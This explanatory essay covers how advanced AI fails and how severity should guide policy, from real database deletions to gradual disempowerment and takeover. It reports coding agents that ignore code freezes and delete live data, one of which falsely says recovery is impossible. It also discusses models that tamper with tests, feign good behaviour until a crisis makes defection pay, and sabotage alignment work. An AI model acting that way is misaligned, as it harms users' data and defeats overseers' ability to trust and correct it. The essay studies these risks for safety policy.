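# What failure of advanced AI systems would look like, and how failure severity should guide risk policy

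## What counts as a failure of advanced AI

Possible failures of advanced AI range from a wrong answer or a wiped database to human extinction, which is among the scenarios that worry some researchers most. Some failures are common and easy to fix. Others have never happened, and people disagree about whether they could, but no one would be able to repair them afterwards. AI risk policy has to deal with both ends of this range, so it needs terms to describe how failures differ.

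### Models, agents and misalignment

Most of the systems at issue run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build such a model in two stages. First they train a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous amount of text and other data. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and a training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. After enough repetitions, the network can handle grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning.

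Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. They increasingly look to this stage for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. They give the model examples of good answers and adjust it towards output that people or automatic checks score highly. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line. The scores shape it, and a score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. If a model earns a high score whenever its code passes a set of tests, training may produce a model that writes good code or one that tampers with the tests. Tampering would be a small case of misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The term describes behaviour and does not imply malice or consciousness.

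An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. A person has to act on a chatbot's bad advice before it has any effect, but an agent can act on its own mistakes with little or no human involvement.

### Hazards, incidents and their causes

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes AI hazards from AI incidents. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, and it becomes an AI incident when the harm occurs. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and financial loss counts as harm to property.

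A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, so it counts as a hazard. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let one piece of software log in to another. Little harm followed, but criminals could have done a lot if they had found the database first.

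Perset and Aranda define two categories more severe than the ordinary incident. A serious incident covers any death, and an AI disaster, the more severe of the two, disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. "Catastrophe" has no such settled definition, but writers on AI risk mostly reserve it for harm at least as severe as a disaster. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

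These grades measure harm, whatever its cause. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey by an international panel of scientists, sorts causes into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In malicious use, or misuse, a person intends the harm and the system may work as designed. Gomez and colleagues cite a group linked to the Chinese state that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure.

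A malfunction is a failure of the system itself. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the panel classes possible loss of control as a malfunction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, further distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which involve no misaligned aim. They argue that pure malfunctions could still occur if misalignment were solved, because nobody can rule them out in advance.

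Systemic risks come from the combined effect of many systems or many uses, each of which may look harmless alone. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Investigators cannot tell from any single conversation how much of this the chatbot causes, and the harm has no starting moment or single incident for them to examine.

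Some real cases are hard to classify. Gomez and colleagues also describe a coding agent that researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator and underlying model remain unknown, so it is unclear whether someone directed the agent to attack the maintainer or it did so unprompted.

### Six dimensions of a failure

Severity is how many people a failure harms and how badly. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost people can restore the situation before the failure. Persistence is how hard it is to stop a harmful process once it has begun.

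People easily confuse persistence, which is how hard a failure is to stop, with reversibility, which is whether its damage can be undone. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of falling dominoes, where interrupting the fall is a separate task from standing the fallen dominoes back up. A computer worm can be very hard to stop, yet technicians can wipe and reinstall the machines it reached. When someone deletes a file that has no copy, the file can't be recovered even though the deletion is already over.

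Gomez and colleagues assess reversibility in four steps: containing the harm, regaining control, restoring the technical state and restoring the state of society. A bank, for example, might have its computers running again by the evening but take years to regain its depositors' trust.

Speed is the time from the start of a failure to its full harm, and it matters mainly relative to how fast people can respond. Detectability is how soon and how reliably someone notices the failure. According to Gomez and colleagues, for most types of AI incident the developer is almost the only party able to see a hazard forming and has the least incentive to report it, while those who could assess the harm cannot see the event that set it off. Correlation is the extent to which many systems fail together because they share a cause, a design or a dependence.

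A failure can rate high on one dimension and low on another. A single death is irreversible but limited in scale. A national blackout affects millions of people, and engineers can usually restore the power, though they cannot revive a patient who died when a ventilator stopped. Definitions in use do not always separate scale from reversibility. Perset and Aranda count a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible". A vast blackout that ended after two days would not meet that criterion, although the deaths and losses it caused could meet others.

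There is little evidence on how the dimensions vary in practice. Stix and colleagues plotted 12 published loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, but they used the same estimate of economic damage for both, so the plot cannot show a scenario that is high on one and low on the other. The six dimensions are separate questions to ask about a failure, but the answer to one can affect the answer to another, as when damage grows because nobody notices it.

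### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was "vibe coding" an app, which means he described the software he wanted in ordinary language and left the programming to an AI agent, in this case Replit's. About nine days in, the agent deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

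Accounts agree that the agent made changes during a freeze, but how emphatic its instructions were is less certain than retellings suggest. SaaStr links eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), however, Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings after complaining about a different problem, a 4,000-record database that the agent had filled with fictional people. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin never published the full sequence of prompts. It also calls "production" a grand word for what was clearly a quickly built pet project.

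The deleted records were recovered. The agent had written that a rollback, which resets an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. On 19 July, a day after making the deletion public, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which may mean only that Lemkin ran the rollback without the agent's help. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that backups existed and that one click would restore a project. SaaStr calls the recovery successful and doesn't mention any records that remained lost.

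The case ranks low on severity because it affected one company and some 2,400 records, and nobody was injured. It was reversible within about a day, with some work and a good deal of alarm. Persistence was also low, though not zero. The deletion had finished before Lemkin saw it, but on 20 July the agent broke another freeze within seconds, and Lemkin concluded that Replit offered no way to enforce one. Lemkin could still have stopped using the product. The deletion was fast. The agent described destroying "months of work in seconds", but the building had taken about nine days, so such messages should be treated with care.

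The agent's false statement about recovery was much harder to detect than the deletion, which left an obviously empty database. The statement also nearly did more damage, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still there. SaaStr attributes the false statement partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups.

On correlation, the failure harmed only one customer, but other Replit apps had the same weakness. At the time, they used a single database for both testing and live use, so an agent experimenting on any of them was working on live data.

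The public record does not show whether this was misalignment or a pure malfunction. The agent acted against explicit instructions, which suggests misalignment. It also generated text about having "panicked" at empty query results, but a language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence about them. Replit's main remedy, which it began within days, was to separate test databases from live ones. This protects live data whether an agent is misaligned or malfunctioning.

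### Changing one fact at a time

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, did this with a single command that took nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The agent had found a long-lived access token on disk, and the hosting company, Railway, ran such commands immediately with no way to undo them, as Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog.

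Railway first said that the data could not be recovered. Days later it restored the data, apparently in full, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Deletions now become final only after 48 hours. But the interruption had lasted more than 30 hours and halted some clients' business, and restoring the data could not recover the trade they lost.

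An AI agent working on a Swedish television production reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, the backup failed, and the producers had to cut the whole season again from raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor" instead of AI. Whatever the cause, the producers lost months of work and could recreate the season only because the raw footage had survived.

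Now suppose the agent had wiped a thousand companies' databases at once. The harm would be a thousand times larger, and the risk would be harder to detect by counting incidents. Suppose each of a thousand companies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a deletion in a given year. If the failures are independent, the expected number is one a year, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is roughly one in nine million. If the failures are perfectly correlated, because every company runs the same agent with the same flaw, the expected number is still one a year, but all thousand companies lose their data together in one year out of every thousand, on average, and no company does in the other 999. Over a typical decade, an observer would count about ten incidents in the independent case and most likely none in the correlated one, and so might well call the correlated arrangement safer.

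Recovery is also harder when many customers have a problem at once. One customer gets the chief executive's attention over a weekend, but a thousand would compete for the same support staff and could not rely on one another for help while they waited. EU financial regulation already requires firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues found that AI rules such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 treat each incident separately.

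Last, suppose the damage had gone unnoticed for a year. People would notice a missing database sooner than that, so suppose the damage consisted of false entries mixed in with true ones, similar to the fictional people in Lemkin's other database. Under the rules in Replit's *Data recovery* as of December 2026, the company keeps a continuous history of a live database for seven days by default and 28 at most, and extending the period does not restore history that has already expired. Once the last clean copy expires, every remaining copy contains the false entries. That day is the point of no return, after which nobody can correct the failure, and nobody would notice it at the time. Even a year-old copy would help only partly, since restoring it would discard a year of genuine records, and by then the false ones would have spread into invoices, mailing lists and decisions.

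The agent's mistake could be equally likely in every version of the story, so policymakers who considered only likelihood would treat them all alike. If they judged failures by size, they would focus on the thousand companies and might miss the one firm that lost everything. Judging by reversibility would lead them to include that firm, but they could then miss a huge failure that everyone recovers from within a week. Should policy on advanced AI be based on how likely a failure is, how large it is, or whether anyone can undo it?

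## Gradual loss of human influence

In the last version of the database story, false entries spread for a year and nobody noticed when the last clean copy expired. Some researchers think a whole society could pass a point of no return in a similar way, while its economy was growing and most of its AI systems seemed to work well. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, if people handed over one task after another, often for good reasons, until their own decisions had little effect on the world.

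### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this kind of failure in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by arguing that persuading Bob to vote for Alice is easier than helping Bob decide whether she deserves his vote. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many messages and keep the ones that work, but no quick result shows whether help with the decision was any good. Christiano draws the same contrast between other pairs of goals, such as raising people's reported life satisfaction and actually helping them live good lives.

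Trial and error already works better for goals that people can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap between these goals and those that are hard to measure, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever raises a score. Institutions that use it will get much better at hitting measurable targets, but their ability to judge whether the targets are worth hitting won't keep up.

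People rely on proxies for what they want, and these work well at first. A company that makes a profit is usually selling something people want. But a company can also profit by deceiving customers or capturing its regulators, and a powerful enough search will find those methods too. For a while, people notice and respond with better measures and bans on the worst abuses. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to repair unaided, so they turn to AI for the repairs. Those repairs also depend on trial and error, and people judge them by easily measured results.

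People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Many will vaguely sense it, but they will also be getting richer, and experts will disagree about whether automated institutions are worse than the lobbyists and corrupt officials of the past. Campaigns for reform may be large but poorly targeted. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The rest of the post describes a more sudden failure caused by AI systems that seek influence.

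### Policing by the numbers

In one of Christiano's examples, police forces reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, but eventually they do it by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Christiano doesn't describe the stages in between, but invented figures can illustrate them.

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report half of them, so the police record 500. The mayor asks an AI system to reduce the recorded number. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of the burglaries, leaving 900, of which residents would report 450. A longer reporting form would prevent no burglaries, but it would deter one in five of the people who now report, so the recorded number would fall further, to 400. The system could choose the longer form without any dishonest intention, by testing twenty versions and keeping the one that produced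 the fewest reports.

The city finds out because it also surveys a sample of residents about burglaries, including those they never reported. Many countries run such surveys, partly because police records miss so much. The mayor adds the survey to the system's target. Now the system can also improve its score by changing people's answers, and reassuring messages turn out to help. The mayor then appoints auditors, who have far more messages and case files than they can read, so they use AI too. The city judges the audit system by how many problems it finds and how satisfied officials are with its reports. After several rounds of this, every indicator looks good, but the officials who must decide whether burglary has really fallen know little about it beyond those indicators.

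This example also shows a weakness in the argument. People whose homes have been broken into know it, regardless of the official figures, and they can vote against the mayor. The failure would go uncorrected only if manipulation changed what residents believe about their own street, or if residents lost the power to act on what they know. Christiano expects both in the long run but gives reasons rather than evidence. The drift is easier to imagine where nobody experiences the outcome directly, as with the effects of a law over thirty years.

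### Companies that trade with one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which technology firms begin selling AI "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do most of their job. Companies that don't adopt it start to lose business, so automation spreads, and largely automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Critch calls this network the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of its human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

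At first people benefit because the web sells them plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, since competition law is based mainly on harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. In this story, unlike Christiano's, people eventually agree that something has gone badly wrong. By then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them, and the web gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

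Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and a third time with banks that automate and governments that demand detailed reports, but the ending is the same. In the third version, countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or decline in importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would leave its competitors to carry on. Critch therefore wants policy to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safer.

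Competition alone is not enough to produce this outcome. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson (2025) points out that an owner could let an AI system make as much money as possible, with no oversight, and still keep the money. A loyal automated company should then compete as well as a disloyal one. The companies in Critch's scenario are disloyal because their real objectives are opaque products of their training, which is a form of misalignment. If they were loyal, the main remaining danger would be the familiar one of companies profiting by using up shared resources, such as clean water. Governments have a mixed record on that problem, but they have solved it many times.

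### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to culture and the state. They propose that these systems have served people tolerably well so far because they have depended on people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has an incentive to keep them productive and reasonably content. If it were funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it would have little incentive to make sure citizens were represented.

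Culture has been under a similar constraint. Ideas that left a population unable to work tended to ruin the society that held them. If AI did the work, a society could keep running on ideas that were terrible for its people. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses of influence in one area would worsen losses in others. For example, AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise and protect themselves. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. It warns that the loss would be "global and permanent" and could end in extinction.

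The new claim here is that institutions behave well because they need people, and the evidence for it is mixed. One commenter on Davidson's post observes that even very bad governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and credits this to the citizens' economic value. States that live on oil revenue are a partial test of what happens when that value falls. Many of them are authoritarian, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can sometimes outlast a change in incentives. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, though, so even Norway is far from the case Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

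Davidson also asks why the economy, culture and the state should make one another worse. Davidson argues that they start in fairly good condition, so they might equally well support one another. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that they might, but that the reverse could easily happen, especially if people came to believe they should give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Neither side has a model that shows which outcome is more likely.

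### Accumulated damage

In Christiano's story, society may go on working, with people at its margins. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead describes an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until some trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh distinguishes this from a decisive risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

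The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated material has made reasoned public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into insecure household devices. None of these problems threatens human survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents, and already unstable financial markets crash. Distrust and disinformation hinder the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

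Kasirzadeh's distinction connects harms that people usually treat as ethical issues, such as surveillance and manipulation, with the risk of existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over the development of advanced AI for decisive risks, and a network of bodies monitoring particular sectors for accumulative ones, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network would find many warning signs in the 2040 scenario, where conditions get visibly worse for years, but it might find far fewer in Christiano's scenario, where the indicators keep improving.

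The claim that the collapse would be permanent has less support. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread, but most of the economies and supply chains it disrupted recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would last.

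### Would loyal advisers give warning?

Davidson thinks that if developers learn to build AI systems that tell the truth and do what their owners want, most of the danger to those owners disappears. The leaders of the main AI powers and companies could ask where events were heading, and their advisers would tell them. These leaders number in the dozens, have strong reasons to keep their power, and could negotiate. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power in a few hands or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

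A commenter replied that leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them, even when better ones are available. Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side, imagining a world where around 20 companies make frontier models and hundreds more sell products based on them. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them, and truthful assistants make the sellers look bad, so companies gradually stop offering honest answers on certain subjects. A minority still uses truthful systems, but other people take its warnings as attacks on their status. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check. Davidson also thinks advisers are more likely to give adequate warning that everyone is about to die than that the future will be much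 worse than it could have been.

Kulveit raises the more basic problem of whom the advisers are loyal to. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as an institution, officials may approve decisions that none of them really makes. If the systems are loyal to one person, such as the president, a republic starts to turn into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that helps people keep correcting it, would solve exactly this problem. That may be right, but someone would still have to decide who does the correcting.

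### Legal control and real control

Most people could lose their wages to automation without humanity losing its wealth. Davidson argues that people own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever is left. On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among people. That would be a very serious failure, but it differs from the loss of human control, and some humans could still reverse it.

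The replies concern how secure ownership would be. Property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them. According to one reply to Davidson, someone who loses their savings but can still work will get by, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. A population that lived entirely on dividends and state payments would be in the pensioner's position. Ownership may also give owners little control in practice. Kulveit gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax authority. The present king has almost no say over the money it collects, although medieval kings had a great deal of say over the customs its predecessors collected for them.

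Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, James II lost the throne, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the others. This is a good objection to the analogy, since it makes the history look more like a series of open struggles than a gradual process that nobody noticed. But Kulveit's general point still holds, since a person can keep a title, and even the legal right to an income, long after losing any say over what happens.

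### Whether slow change leaves time to correct it

A gradual failure ought to be easier to deal with than a sudden one because people can study it as it develops. Davidson adds that they would have powerful AI to help them, including millions of systems working on alignment. If those systems were only slightly misaligned, they might soon make their successors better aligned. Davidson concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait until the problem appears.

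Competition is the main reason to doubt Davidson's view. He is probably right if safe AI systems perform about as well as unsafe ones, because then nobody has to choose between keeping control and staying competitive. One of Kulveit's co-authors instead expects unsafe systems to perform much better, so that companies and states would not use safe systems even though they knew how to build them. Much of the disagreement is about the size of this performance gap, which nobody knows for systems far more capable than today's.

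The people who could reverse the change may also not want to. The same co-author imagines leaders accepting a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over and does as it likes. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the others to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. Davidson's case for the other side includes the possibility that people will increasingly care only about the near future or come to believe that AI deserves to replace humanity. Davidson doubts that values would shift so far, partly because cultures often change as older generations die, and people may be living much longer by then. The response was that old people usually lose their influence well before they die.

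All these accounts may underestimate opposition. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the loss of influence. People organise against technologies that threaten them. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. The European Union and China also regulate AI in ways that the United States does not, so a global and permanent loss of influence would have to overcome several quite different political systems.

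This makes a smooth loss of human power hard to believe, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and expects many people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend the industry. In Critch's third version, governments cannot close the production web without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Time helps only if people notice the problem, agree on what to do, and act before acting requires too great a sacrifice.

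### What could people measure now?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work Claude led. The estimate, which used ratings from Anthropic's own models, measures delegation, not loss of control. A research director can leave most of the work to staff and still choose the projects, reject the results or close the laboratory. The 26% figure does not indicate whether Anthropic's employees had kept or lost these powers.

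Other evidence fits this reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 programming sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products, but the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

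However, AI may be starting to decide what to do as well as how to do it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in a project. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is closer to setting the direction of research than writing code is. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on use outside the laboratory. Researchers studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. The rise in the share from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that a gradual process can still be fast.

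From July to September 2026, wages and benefits for US employees made up only 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that this year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The rest includes profits, rent, interest, the earnings of the self-employed, taxes on production and an allowance for worn-out equipment, none of which is income paid to machines. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits, which belong to shareholders, reached a record share. At most, the figures support Davidson's prediction that income will move from workers to owners.

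AI may not be the main cause of the fall in labour's share of income. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that, on a different measure, the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That was two decades before ChatGPT. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had fallen to 52.8%, and Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the latest fall to output growing faster than wages. AI may have contributed to that growth, but we can't tell how much from the share alone.

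Control could also be tested more directly. An organisation could switch off its AI systems for a day and record which work stopped and how long people took to resume it. It could also track how often supervisors reject an AI system's decisions. A low rate might mean that the decisions are good or that nobody is checking them, so the organisation would also need to plant some errors and count how many the supervisors catch. Governments could check official indicators against independent ones, as researchers check police records against crime surveys, and publish the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on work. If that share fell steadily while officials caught fewer planted errors each year, the evidence for Kulveit's argument would be much stronger than it is now.

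## Sudden loss of control to misaligned systems

A slow loss of influence could end abruptly. The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which he calls "going out with a bang", begins in the same heavily automated society as the first, but some of its AI systems seek influence for themselves. They do useful work in companies, government offices and security services for years, and then many of them stop doing it at about the same time.

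### Why training might reward influence-seeking

Suppose that training for high scores produces a system that understands the world in detail and aims to gain influence, such as money, computing power or a say in decisions. This system has a good reason to score well, because developers deploy the models that do and retrain or discard the rest. It could score as well as a system that simply aims to do the job, and developers could not then use the scores to tell which one they had.

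Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Influence is useful for many goals, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seekers may be more common than systems with the intended goal. But training changes a model in small steps. A model may pick up roughly the right goals while it is still too crude to gain anything by pleasing its trainers, and later steps may only refine those goals. If the goals are still slightly wrong when the model becomes sophisticated, however, a step towards more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a step towards the right goal. Christiano thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

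Influence-seeking behaviour in AI systems would be difficult to remove once present. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Christiano compares the safeguards to an immune system, which has to recognise what it is fighting. When AI systems can outthink human inspectors, inspection has to be automated, and training the automated inspectors may favour influence-seeking in the same way.

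### Why the break would come during a crisis

As long as people can recover from a failure, a system that openly seizes resources will probably lose them again, so it does better by behaving well. Some systems may still occasionally fail badly. In one of Christiano's examples, an automated company disappears with the money. The incentives change once society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together.

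As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a system can expect 10 units of influence if it keeps behaving well. If it turns on its users, it gets 100 units if society cannot recover and nothing if people shut it down. Turning on them therefore yields more influence on average once the chance that society cannot recover exceeds 10%. If that chance is 2% in ordinary years and 15% in a war, the system behaves well for years and turns during the war. Other systems with similar aims would reach the same threshold at about the same time, even without communicating. The first to turn would also make recovery less likely, which would lead more cautious systems to turn too.

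Christiano expects the loss of control to happen during a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because a crisis weakens society's ability to recover and also causes the first shocks. Many of the systems that fail might not be seeking influence. They would fail because the crisis put them in situations unlike those they were trained on, and frightened people would also make mistakes. At first the result might look like the collapse of any complex and fragile system. But when people tried to rebuild, capable AI systems would work against them, and people probably could not get rid of those systems.

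Misaligned systems could also take control without violence. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. The leaders might panic and respond at once, but their response would depend on similar systems and could fail in the same way. Influence-seeking systems might also gain control legally or by deceiving people.

Readers complained that the post lacked concrete detail. Later work has supplied some, most notably an argument in numbered steps by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and *AI 2027*, a story that gives dates for its events.

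### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with the wrong goal has a reason to seek it.

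Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| | Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
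| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for premise 5 is therefore the chance that AI disempowers humanity given that misaligned systems have already done as much damage as about six Hurricane Katrinas. Multiplying all six probabilities gives an overall chance of roughly 5%.

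Because the estimate is a product, halving the probability of any one premise halves it. Certainty about premise 6 would raise the estimate only to 5.4%, while certainty about premise 3 would raise it to 12.8%. Premise 1 is easier to accept than it was in 2021. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Someone who is certain of premises 1 and 2 but keeps Carlsmith's other probabilities gets an estimate of 9.9%.

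Small changes to the premises' probabilities can change the total a lot if they all go in the same direction. Subtracting ten percentage points from each premise lowers the total to 1.6%, and adding ten to each, with the last capped at 100%, raises it to 12.7%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

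This method may underestimate the risk. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low, and each extra premise tends to lower the total. Carlsmith reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but conceded that this was a weak check for someone already used to the longer version. The figure also omits some routes to the same outcome, such as power-seeking by systems that lack one of the three properties. Other considerations suggest the estimate may be too high. Carlsmith suspects that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and notes that most of the people who discussed the subject with him were already worried about it. The 5% is a rough personal estimate, and the table is most useful for finding which premise two people disagree about.

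### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors, tells the story of an AI takeover and gives dates for its events. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that people took the forecast seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier one, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had come to read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after he wrote it.

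In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 it has a model that programs better than any human. By September a successor, Agent-4, is making a year's progress in AI methods every week. Agent-4's goals differ from those its developers intended, and researchers find signs that it has been sabotaging their alignment work. The evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is close behind, so in one of two endings the company keeps using Agent-4, which then designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor is helpful and charming while governments give it more and more control, and in 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, it kills most of humanity with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company slows down, switches to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

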